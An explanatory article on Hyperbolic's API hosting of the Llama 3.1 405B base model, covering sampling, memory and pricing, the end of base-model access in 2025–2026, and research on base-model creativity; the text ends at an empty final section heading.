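# Hyperbolic's inference API and its hosting of Llama 3.1 405B Base

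## What a base model is, and why one of 405 billion parameters needs a host

Hyperbolic is a US company that rents out computing power and sells access to open-weight language models, whose parameters others can download and run. Through its inference API, a customer's program sends text to Hyperbolic's machines, which run the model and send back the output. In August 2024 the company began offering the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest language model Meta had released. A base model has completed only the first and most expensive stage of training, so it can continue a text but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

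### Prediction and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and that an English token averages just under four characters. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

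Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of text. At each position in a passage, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture for a general audience, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) walks through one such update, which raises the probability of the correct token from 3% to about 4%. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to encode a good deal of knowledge, because a model that encodes some chemistry can more easily predict the next word of a chemistry article. Karpathy compares the result to a lossy zip file of the internet.

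The software generates text from the same probabilities. It draws one token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it reaches a length limit or the model produces a token that marks the end. Each draw changes the input for the next, so two runs from the same prompt soon diverge.

The function that turns scores into probabilities is the softmax. It usually includes a setting called temperature, *T*, which the user can choose:

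pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and that after "The cat sat on the" the model scored "mat" at 2, "floor" at 1 and "moon" at 0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "mat" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures spread the same scores differently:

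| Temperature | "mat" | "floor" | "moon" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and every run gives the same text. As the temperature rises, the probabilities of the three tokens each approach one third. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the distribution that the model learned in pretraining. The loss is calculated from that same distribution. If the training text had continued with "moon", the loss at that position would have been −ln 0.090, or 2.41, compared with 0.41 for "mat".

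### What instruction training adds

An instruct model is a base model that has had further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. According to Karpathy, the first stage of this training uses the same algorithm as pretraining and changes only the data. The model trains on conversations instead of web pages, and people, now with much help from other language models, write the kind of answers the company wants. He estimates roughly three months for pretraining and three hours for this stage. Meta put Llama 3.1 through several rounds of further training and added direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes safety training as part of this further training too. The base model therefore hasn't been trained to refuse requests, although Meta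 did filter adult sites and pages full of personal information out of its pretraining data.

An instruct model typically answers "What is 2+2?" and stops. Karpathy gave the same question to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B three times. The first continuation began with the answer, 4, and then became an essay on objective truth. The second consisted of questions about whether the answer was 4 or 22 and how the reader knew. The third was text from a blog page, including a notice that the post was featured and had no comments yet.

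All three continuations are normal for a base model, because all three occur on the web. Sometimes an answer follows a question, sometimes more questions follow, as on a worksheet, and sometimes the page ends and the comment section begins. Training on conversations moves nearly all the probability onto one kind of continuation, the helpful reply.

To get something useful from a base model, the user has to write a text whose likely continuation is what they want. Including examples works well. Karpathy typed ten English words, each followed by a colon and its Korean translation, then the word "teacher" and a colon. The model continued with the correct Korean word, though he never asked for a translation. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its parameters, so what it picked up doesn't carry over to a new prompt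 without the examples.

### Completion requests and chat requests

An API can take in text in two ways, but only the completion request, which sends a plain string and gets back its continuation, suits a base model. The download page for Meta's base weights gives a sample with the prompt "Once upon a time,", a limit of 512 tokens (about 2,000 characters of English) and a temperature of 0.5.

A chat request contains a list of messages, each labeled with a role such as "user" or "assistant". Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that language models, whether or not they are trained for chat, continue a single sequence of tokens. The provider's software therefore uses a template to join the messages into one sequence, with control tokens between them.

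Meta's documentation page *Llama 3.1* gives the prompt formats for the base and instruct models. A prompt for the base model contains only a start-of-text token followed by the user's text. In a prompt for the instruct model, each message also needs a header that names the role between two control tokens, and another control token to end the turn. The prompt ends with a header for the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply.

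Those extra tokens are untrained in the Llama 3 base model, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. A chat request would therefore wrap the question in symbols whose meaning the model never learned. Even chat-trained models do drastically worse with the wrong control tokens, according to Hugging Face, and no chat tokens are right for a base model. A base model also hasn't learned to end a turn. The only stop token it produces marks the end of a whole text, so it may well answer a question and then invent the next one.

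Users can still have a conversation with a base model by typing it out as plain text, with names and colons, and sending it as a completion request. Plain text also lets them control the whole input, so they can stop in the middle of a sentence or start with the masthead of an imaginary newspaper. A provider that accepts only chat requests in effect denies users access to the base model, even if it has the weights.

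### Llama 3.1 405B and the scarcity of base models

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, in base and instruct versions, alongside smaller models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta pretrained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens of data running to the end of 2023, using up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. About half of the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented it as probably the largest and most capable model that anyone could download. The download is free but requires contact details and acceptance of a licence, under which firms with more than 700 million monthly users must request separate permission. Newer models have long since overtaken it, and ApX's *Llama 3.1 405B*, a page of specifications and rankings, puts it 167th overall.

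Llama 3.1 405B stood out because its base version was public. Karpathy's explanation is that companies rarely release base models because they are half-finished products and customers want answers. OpenAI's record fits this. *Getting Started with Base Models*, an undated community guide, lists code-davinci-002, which OpenAI has withdrawn, and the base version of GPT-4, which only researchers with private access can use. Safety is probably another reason, since a company that adds refusals in later training has little incentive to release the version without them.

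Meta was an exception, and remained one with its next generation of models, Llama 4. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records base versions of both Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Maverick, the larger, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all 405 billion for every token.

### The memory sum

That density is what makes it hard to run. Each new token requires a pass through all the parameters, so they need to sit in the fast memory of the GPUs. Meta released the weights in BF16, a number format that takes 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

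405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, and the usual server holds eight of them, so it has 640 GB in total, too little for the model in BF16. Dell, which sells such servers, recommends joining two of them. On the day of the release, vLLM (2024), an open-source project for serving language models, said the model could run on sixteen GPUs across two servers or on a single server with eight newer GPUs of 141 or 192 GB each. Its software could also move part of the weights to ordinary computer memory, but the project called that a last resort.

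The other option is to store each parameter in fewer bytes. FP8 takes one byte per parameter, which would bring the weights down to 405 GB and leave 235 GB of an ordinary server's memory free. In practice the saving is smaller, because Meta's FP8 version converts only the feed-forward parts of the model's 126 layers, and skips the first and last layers entirely. Based on the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, about 325 billion parameters take one byte each and 80 billion take two, for a total of roughly 485 GB, which still fits on one server.

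FP8 is less precise than BF16, and how much that matters depends on the use. vLLM measured 95.4% for the FP8 model on a set of school mathematics problems, against Meta's 96.8% in BF16. The Llama Team used a model trained to rate answers to compare 100,000 responses in each format, and found hardly any difference. It also warned that without one of its corrections, the FP8 model sometimes produced corrupted text while its benchmark scores stayed high. These checks rate finished answers, but a small shift can change a base model's token probabilities without changing its answer, so anyone who studies those probabilities has more reason to insist on BF16.

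The weights are only part of the load. For every token in the running text the model stores two sets of numbers per layer, known as keys and values, so that it need not recompute them at each step. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, from a maker of storage software, gives the formula: two, times the number of layers, times the number of key/value heads, times the size of a head, times the bytes per number. For Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 that is

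2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token

or about half a megabyte. A text of 8,000 tokens needs some 4 GB, and one that fills the model's whole window of 128,000 tokens needs about 66 GB. (The figure would be sixteen times as high if Meta had not made the model's 128 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values.) This memory comes on top for each user whose text is in progress. The 155 GB or so that Meta's FP8 version leaves free on an eight-GPU server would hold two full-length texts, and not a third.

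Karpathy put the price of renting an H100 at about $3 an hour in early 2025. At that price, the sixteen GPUs needed to run the model in BF16 cost $48 an hour, or nearly $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Somebody also has to know how to split a model across two machines. Meta conceded that a model of this size is "challenging" for the average developer.

A host can run the model for less per request because it serves many customers. Snowflake, a data company that also serves the model, notes in its account of the engineering that a server is efficient only when it works on many requests at once. In vLLM's early tests, one server with the FP8 version handled 2.8 requests a second, each with about 1,000 tokens in and 128 out. That is about 10,000 requests an hour, at roughly a quarter of a cent each if the GPUs cost $24 an hour. A single teacher or researcher would send far fewer and so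 would pay for a machine that was mostly idle. Although the weights were free, most people could use the base model only if a company kept it loaded and shared it among customers, and the base version had far fewer customers than the instruction-tuned one.

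## How Hyperbolic served open-weight models, and how base-model access ended

Jasper Zhang, a mathematician, and Yuchen Jin, an AI researcher and engineer, founded Hyperbolic in 2022, after many of their friends could not get enough GPUs to run their models. The San Francisco company bought unused GPU time from data centers and individual owners and sold it to developers, according to McGrath (2024), in *AI company Hyperbolic raises $12 million in Series A funding round*. In October 2026, Hyperbolic announced a further $30 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Walden Catalyst, to build a market where customers can buy, sell and resell GPU capacity.

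The inference API sold computing power in much smaller amounts than a GPU-hour. Hyperbolic kept open-weight models loaded and charged for each input and output token.

### One API call

A customer created an account and copied an API key, a secret string that identifies the account, from the settings page. Hyperbolic told customers to protect the key, because anyone who had it had full access to the account. The customer's program then sent the key and the request to an endpoint, the address for one kind of request. Hyperbolic's *Text Generation APIs*, documentation from September 2025 or later, has one endpoint for chat requests and another for completion requests. The body of a completion request to the base model could look like this:

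```
{
  "model": "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B",
  "prompt": "The cat sat on the",
  "max_tokens": 500,
  "temperature": 1
}
```

The first line selects the base version. The assistant version had the same name with "-Instruct" at the end. The 500-token limit matters because a base model often keeps generating text until something stops it.

Hyperbolic used OpenAI's request format, so a program written for OpenAI needed little more than a new address, key and model name. One of the format's optional settings, top_p, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top down until their total reaches *p*, and draws only from those. In the earlier example, at a temperature of 1, "mat" had a probability of 66.5%, "floor" 24.5% and "moon" 9.0%. With top_p at 0.9, "mat" and "floor" together pass the threshold, so the software drops "moon" and rescales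 the others to 73.1% and 26.9%. Sampling from the distribution that the model learned requires leaving top_p at 1.

Another setting, stop, ends the output when a chosen string appears. A user whose prompt is a series of questions and answers can set it to "Question:" so the output ends before the model writes the next question.

Normally the program waits for the whole text. If it requests streaming, the server sends each piece as the model produces it, then sends a line that marks the end. The response can include the number of tokens in the prompt and in the output, and Hyperbolic charged for the sum. A sample response in the documentation has 15 prompt tokens and 150 output tokens, which would cost about seven hundredths of a cent at the base model's price at the time, $4 per million tokens. An account on the basic tier could send 60 requests a minute, and a deposit of $5 raised the limit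 to 600.

### The catalogue of 2024 and 2025

Most of the language models Hyperbolic advertised in 2024 were versions of Llama. By 2025 it also offered two Chinese families, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. The Qwen models included the general assistant Qwen2.5-72B, the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and QwQ-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. An overview Hyperbolic published in 2025 advertised more than 25 models, some of which produced images or speech.

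Hyperbolic announced DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, on 28 January 2025, and V3-0324, an update of DeepSeek's general model, on 24 March. It later added R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of 28 May. The documentation from late 2025 or after gives these prices, which apply equally to input and output:

| Family | Model | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 405B, base or instruct | $4.00 |
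| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | $0.40 |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | $0.10 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | $0.40 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | $0.20 |
| Qwen | QwQ-32B | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324 | $1.25 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | $3.00 |

The two 405B models were the most expensive on the list. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and Hyperbolic charged half as much for it. Size doesn't explain all the price differences, though, since V3-0324 cost five times as much as the version it updated.

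Other price lists differ from this one. LiteLLM is a software library that connects programs to many hosts, and its *Hyperbolic* page lists the 405B instruct model at $5 and R1-0528 at 25 cents. Some of the differences may come from old prices. But the page also misdates two models, putting V3-0324 in March 2024 and R1-0528 in May 2028, so Hyperbolic's own figures are safer.

### The base model arrives

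Hyperbolic announced support for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, around the time Meta released it. Hyperbolic offered the model for free at first, with up to 200 requests a minute.

The base version followed in early August. The best evidence for the date is the 405B base model's page (*Meta*, 2024) on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one account for many hosts and forwards each request to one that has the model. The page dates from 2 August 2024, ten days after Meta released the weights.

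Hyperbolic added a BF16 version a few weeks later, probably in late August or September. The 2025 overview lists the base model in both FP8 and BF16, which suggests that the August version was FP8.

Hyperbolic's *Llama 3.1 405B Base at BF16* presented the new version mainly as a gain in speed. BF16 is faster than 32-bit formats, which use four bytes per number, but slower than FP8, because the GPUs have to read the parameters from memory to produce a token and BF16 parameters take up more bytes. LiteLLM gives more sensible advice on Hyperbolic's two formats, recommending BF16 where accuracy is critical and FP8 for speed and lower cost.

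BF16 lets a host load the weights Meta published without first rounding most of them, as FP8 requires. This advantage matters mainly to people who measure token probabilities.

### Resellers and prices

People could also use the base model without a Hyperbolic account, through OpenRouter or through Poe, a Quora-owned chat platform with millions of monthly users. Hyperbolic announced a partnership that put seven of its models on Poe, including the 405B base model, which it said had recently become popular in the AI community. The list of Hyperbolic's customers that McGrath published in December 2024 already included Quora.

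Other intermediaries were less useful for this purpose. Hugging Face offered Hyperbolic's models only through chat requests, and LiteLLM documented only the chat endpoint. A developer who found Hyperbolic through either one might not have noticed that it served a base model.

Hyperbolic may have been the only company that served Llama 3.1 405B Base through OpenRouter. In 2026, OpenRouter's *Hyperbolic* page, which listed the company's models, included the base model at $4 per million tokens, the same price as on the model's own page. A later copy of the model's page shows no price or provider, and it would still have shown both if another company had been hosting the model. The community guide *Getting Started with Base Models* also names only Hyperbolic as a host for this model. Hyperbolic was therefore likely the last provider, but these pages don't rule out another in 2024 or 2025, because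 none of them lists the model's providers from those years.

An undated copy of OpenRouter's page lists the model at $2 per million tokens. Copies from 2025 and 2026 list it at $4, as does Hyperbolic's documentation. The price was therefore $4 for at least part of 2025 and into 2026, and most likely $2 before that. The reason for the change is less clear.

None of the listings links a price to a precision. The $2 price may have been for FP8 and the $4 price for BF16, which needs more memory, but the documentation lists a single base model at $4 and doesn't give its format. A researcher using the API at that time therefore couldn't tell from the price or the model's name which version had produced a response.

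The listings also differ on how much text the model would accept. Hyperbolic's documentation gives the full context window of about 131,000 tokens, while three copies of OpenRouter's page give 32,768 tokens, or roughly 125,000 characters of English. Writers with book-length prompts therefore had a reason to use Hyperbolic directly.

For most purposes the model was cheap. Suppose a writer wants 100 continuations of 500 tokens each, all from the same prompt of 2,000 tokens. Each request sends the prompt again:

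100 × (2,000 + 500) = 250,000 tokens

250,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $1

Four fifths of that dollar pays for processing the same prompt 100 times. On the basic tier, sending the 100 requests would take a little under two minutes.

### How access ended

The earliest sign that base-model access was ending is a footnote by André Cabannes, who transcribed the lecture in which Karpathy demonstrated the base model. Cabannes checked the model's BF16 page on Hyperbolic's website in October 2025 and got a 404 (page not found) error, although instruct models were still available on the site.

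That was the page where people could try the model in a browser, and the API seems to have stayed available longer than the page did. A 2026 copy of OpenRouter's model page still lists the $4 price and shows 10 prompt tokens and 829 completion tokens for a recent day, so some host must have been serving the model. If the figures are accurate, OpenRouter's customers were hardly using it any more, since a single request could account for the whole day's use.

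Hyperbolic closed the old API before late October 2026. Hyperbolic's *Inference overview*, which documents the replacement API, says that requests to the old address return a 404 error with a message that the company has decommissioned the endpoint. Old keys no longer work, and the model names have changed.

A developer can fix all of that in a few minutes, but cannot restore access to the base model. The new service, Flux (unrelated to the Flux image model in the old catalogue), has one text-generation endpoint, which accepts only chat requests. According to the documentation, base completion models from the previous API "aren't available". Hyperbolic's *Chat completions* requires a list of messages in every request, so developers cannot send plain text for the model to continue.

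An earlier version of the same documentation also excluded models that accept images. Hyperbolic has since restored image input on five models but still excludes base models.

### What Flux offers

Hyperbolic's *State-of-the-art AI Models*, the product page for Flux, lists eleven models. The prices below are those of 21 October 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output |
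| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
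| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |
| Hy4 Preview | Tencent | 0.834 | 0.042 | 2.501 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

Ten of the eleven models come from Chinese companies, and none from Meta. Hyperbolic now charges more for output than for input, and it discounts cached input, the part of a prompt that the system has recently processed and can reuse. Running the writer's job of 100 continuations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would produce 100 assistant replies instead. It would cost 12 cents, or about 6 cents if every prompt after the first came from the cache, plus any reasoning tokens at the output rate. The old API had no discount for cached input, though one would have suited people who sampled many times from one prompt.

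### Why it ended, and who serves the model now

Hyperbolic gives no reason for dropping base models, either in its documentation or in its October 2026 funding announcement. Cost is the most likely explanation. The GPUs for the BF16 version cost about $48 an hour to rent. To earn that back at $4 per million tokens, Hyperbolic would have had to sell 12 million tokens an hour, equal to 48 of the writer's jobs every hour. The day's use on OpenRouter came to about a third of a cent. Hyperbolic also had its own customers and may have paid less for its GPUs, but the gap between the OpenRouter figure and the rental cost is enormous.

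Hyperbolic's catalogue no longer includes any Llama models or the old Qwen and DeepSeek models. This also suggests that Hyperbolic didn't remove the base model over its lack of safety training, since it could have addressed that concern by removing the base version alone. Other hosts were retiring even the instruct version of Llama 3.1 405B at about this time. LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct*, a directory page, records that Together AI withdrew it in February 2026, IBM in March and Microsoft in June.

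The company's business had also changed. In the funding announcement, Hyperbolic lists inference among many products for managing GPUs and describes it as access to models hosted by Hyperbolic or by external providers. For the externally hosted models, Hyperbolic depends on what those providers offer, which is mostly assistant models.

There is no good evidence that any company now serves the 405B base model to the public by the token. OpenRouter's page for it still exists but lists no price or provider. ModelsLab's *Meta* (2026), a February listing, gives a price, again $4. However, its description is the same as OpenRouter's, and its listed features include multi-turn chat and tool use, which the base model wasn't trained for. ModelsLab probably copied the entry from elsewhere, and the entry doesn't establish that ModelsLab offers a working model.

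The weights are still on Hugging Face, with instructions for running them. Vultr, a cloud company, publishes a command that starts the base model in FP8 on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Hyperbolic suggests that customers who want an unlisted model contact its sales staff or rent GPUs and serve the model themselves.

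## What teachers and writers did with the base model

### Karpathy's demonstration

Karpathy spent about twelve minutes of his February 2025 lecture on Hyperbolic's website, which he called his favorite place to use the base model. He lowered the output limit to about 128 tokens and left the other settings alone. Slides for a Stanford course sent students to the same page.

He began by running "What is 2+2?" three times, which showed viewers that the model was not an assistant and that its output changes from run to run. The rest of the demonstration covered what information such a model contains and how to extract it.

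Karpathy next typed "Here is my top 10 list of landmarks to see in Paris:", which reads like the start of a web page rather than a question. The model reached the ninth landmark before hitting the token limit. Its list included ticket prices, closing days, and an invented remark about how amazing the view was from the Eiffel Tower at night. Karpathy warned against trusting the details. The model is more likely to get a fact right if it appears often on the web, so it is more reliable on the location of the Louvre than on the price of a ticket, which changes every few years while the old pages stay online.

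Karpathy then pasted in the first sentence of Wikipedia's entry on zebras, and the model continued the entry almost word for word. Cabannes, the transcriber, spotted only small differences, such as an added article before "Grévy's zebra". Karpathy attributes this to developers sampling good sources like Wikipedia more often in pretraining, so the model may have trained on this page about ten times. Developers call reproducing text this way regurgitation and try to avoid it in a finished product. It's a risk for writers too, because a polished continuation may be someone else's text.

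The model's training data ends in 2023, before the US presidential election of November 2024. Karpathy gave the model the opening of Wikipedia's article on that election, up to a description of Donald Trump as a former president. In the first continuation, Trump and Mike Pence beat Hillary Clinton and Tim Kaine. In the second, Trump and Ron DeSantis beat Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Both continuations correctly had Trump winning, but the prompt probably helped, since it listed the Republican ticket first, where an encyclopedia would normally put the winner. Both false versions are in the same confident prose as the zebra article, so a reader who didn't know the facts could not tell which text the model had memorized and which it had made up.

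Karpathy prompted the model with a list of English words and their Korean translations. After "teacher", the model added a new entry, "morning", which he had not typed, because it was continuing the word list.

Finally, he made the model act as an assistant by prompting alone. He had ChatGPT write a conversation between a human and a helpful AI assistant, in which the assistant introduces itself, explains photosynthesis and drafts an email asking for a day off. He pasted this into Hyperbolic and added "Why is the sky blue?" as the human's next line. The model wrote the assistant's reply, an explanation that began with Rayleigh scattering. When he sent the question without the conversation, the model produced further questions about clouds and hurricanes, then an advertisement for an exhibition on the history of meteorology. Including the conversation had roughly the same effect as instruction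 training, but only for that prompt.

### Looming

Karpathy reran prompts to show that the outputs differ. Some writers rerun prompts to choose among the outputs, a practice called looming after the program Loom. Its documentation, *loom*, describes the program as an interface for writing "branching texts" with language models.

The writer starts with an opening and asks for several continuations, picks one, and asks for several more from the end of the longer text. With an invented opening and three continuations each time, the first two steps might look like this:

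```
The letter came on a Tuesday,
├─ A   and nobody in the house could read it.
├─ B   addressed to my father, who had been dead for six years.
│      ├─ B1   My mother put it with the others.
│      ├─ B2   "He'll want to see this," she said.
│      └─ B3   It was a gas bill.
└─ C   which was the day the dog ran off.
```

Here the writer chose B and now has three ways to go on. After four steps there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths through the tree. Generating all of them would take 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 continuations, but a writer who picks one branch at each step needs only 12. The rejected branches stay in the tree, so the writer can go back to "It was a gas bill" if the mother turns out to be a dull character.

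Each request resends the text so far. With an opening of 500 tokens and continuations of 100, the 12 requests use 9,000 tokens, which would cost 3.6 cents at Hyperbolic's later price of $4 per million.

For looming, *Getting Started with Base Models* points readers to Loomsidian, a version of Loom that runs inside the note-taking program Obsidian. According to the plugin's description, *loom(sidian)*, pressing Ctrl+Space at any point in the text generates a set number of continuations from there and adds them to a tree in the sidebar. The *Loom plugin for Obsidian* page adds that another pane shows the full text of the current branch beside its siblings. Obsidian Stats, which tracks plugins, has counted 5,970 downloads, so few people used it, even among those who write with language models.

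Programmers could use *llm-hyperbolic* to send prompts from a command line. It had separate commands for the base model and its FP8 version, which suggests that for a time customers could choose the precision by name. One sample prompt on its page is "Transcending physicality, merging with the cosmic overmind". The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer also built a playground where people could try Hyperbolic's base model in a browser.

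### What users said they valued

Hyperbolic advertised the base model with endorsements. By its account, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside stressed that base models are raw and unpredictable compared with models trained on human feedback. Kyle Boddy, another early user, was excited by their potential compared with prompting an instruct model. Karpathy had noted that they can produce creative and highly varied text "when prompted correctly". These are Hyperbolic's summaries of social media posts, and it had no reason to include complaints because it was selling access to the model.

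*The Instruct Monomyth*, an essay from Nous Research, a company that trains open-weight models, is at least a first-hand source. The essay complains that instruct models have "one voice through the ages", which offers to help and then apologizes that it can't, and it calls for base models "to see the whole turtle". Much of the essay jumps from image to image, as base-model text tends to, and a model may have written part of it. Still, it is clear enough that these users wanted many voices and thought instruction training had left them with one.

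Hyperbolic claimed that base models are "far more creative and capable" than instruction-tuned ones. The claim about capability is hard to defend for most purposes, since an instruct model will do what it is asked, while a base model may produce something else, such as an advertisement for an exhibition. Researchers have tested the claim about creativity in several ways.

### Variety and originality

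West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four aligned versions of each, which had been trained further on instructions or preferences. One was Meta's instruct model, and the other three came from different stages of Tulu, an open training recipe.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. All the aligned models favored 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more than any other number, but their answers were far closer to uniform. When the task was a sequence of ten numbers, the base models repeated themselves about as often as real chance does, typically three times, while the aligned models mostly avoided repeats, as people do when they try to look random. (The base model didn't win on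 everything. Across all the 70B sequences, three of the four aligned versions used the eleven numbers more evenly.)

Being predictable is a bigger disadvantage in a game. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, a perfectly random player escapes six times in seven, for a net score of 71 (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses). The 70B base model scored 51, the best aligned model 6, and Meta's instruct model −38.

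West and Potts also ran a poetry contest. The 70B base model and two aligned versions of it wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, paid annotators compared five poems from each model in pairs, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and preference. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality, one for preference and none for pleasantness. One of the base model's coffee poems opens "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one by Meta's instruct model opens "In brewed aroma delight takes flight".

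Four topics is a small sample, and the contest's format suits a model with uneven output, because one striking poem wins even if the other four are poor. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. But writers who use looming also keep only the best of several attempts, so the contest is a fairer test of that use than an average would be.

A larger study of fiction also found more variety in the base model, though with less flattering results. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, and had four of those copies continue human stories. Most of the stories, 3,023 of them, came from *The New Yorker*. The researchers cut each story at four points, generated five continuations from each cut, and used software to classify the emotion of every sentence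 and measure the style. For the *New Yorker* stories the results were roughly these:

| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Fully trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

The base model's fiction is overwrought, while the fully trained model's is flat. In Li and colleagues' percentages, the base model has 27 points more conflict than human writing, and the trained model has about 12 points less. The trained model is also closer to human writing on surprise, and the two are equally far from it on neutral sentences. These figures don't support their argument that the trained model ends up farther from human writing on emotion than the base model was.

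The most relevant result for looming is that, after full training, the five continuations of a single opening varied in style only about 40% as much as the base model's. A writer who asks an assistant for three continuations therefore gets three that are much more alike. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the base model received only the story and the later versions also received an instruction in chat format. The study had no human readers, so its results don't show which continuations were better.

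### The 405B model itself

Neither study used the model that Hyperbolic served. Its size alone doesn't show how random its output would be, because the 70B models were less random than the 8B ones in the single-number test. Three linguists in Prague, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), did test it in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of each of 500 British texts of many genres and compared each continuation with what the author wrote next.

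They counted 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and combined them into six dimensions of style, one of which runs from narrative to non-narrative. For each dimension they took the average gap between model and author and divided it by the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. The overall score is the length of the vector of those six numbers:

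B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

Llama 3.1 405B Base had the best score in English, ahead of GPT-4.5 and several Claude and Gemini models. On average, its style shifted about as much as a human author's does between two parts of the same text. The instruct version failed completely on some texts. In one example, the base model continued a memoir about the word "hope" in the author's hesitant voice, while GPT-4.5 produced "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope". The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold against current assistants.

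This is evidence of good mimicry, which a novelist may want more than originality. It also supports the complaint about a single voice. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports that the phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words across all the models' English output and never in the human originals, and that it is rare or absent in the base models' texts.

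Raising an assistant's temperature doesn't seem to work well as a way to get the same variety. West and Potts still found the bias towards 7 after adjusting for temperature, and Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1.

### What the variety costs

A base model has no instruction to follow, so its long outputs wander or repeat themselves. Milička and colleagues observed that at a temperature of 1 the models tended to drift from the prompt's topic or style, and that at 0 some of them repeated the same sentence or paragraph. Both the base and instruct versions of the 405B model were unusable in Czech. Even in Karpathy's short demonstration, the first false election report named the Trump and Pence ticket twice in the same words.

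Looming lets the writer cut a branch as soon as it drifts or loops, but this takes constant attention. It helps less with invented facts, which look no different from true ones. Prompting also takes work. Karpathy needed a page of conversation to get an answer that an instruct model would give to the question alone, and he had an instruct model write the page. *Getting Started with Base Models* says that base models are harder to work with, and that Llama's are less suited to direct use than some others because of how Meta finished their pretraining.

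Some researchers have tried to get a base model's variety without its drawbacks by pairing it with an aligned model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a system in which the two models share the writing of a text. With models from the Llama 3 8B family, the pair produced more varied answers than two aligned models working together. In longer stories, the pair's plots and emotional arcs varied more than those of the aligned model alone, at comparable quality. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) uses such pairs to create training data for a single model, which learns when to switch to the base model's looser style. This method needs a base model only while the training data is being made, rather than every time it writes.

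## What researchers could learn from the hosted base model

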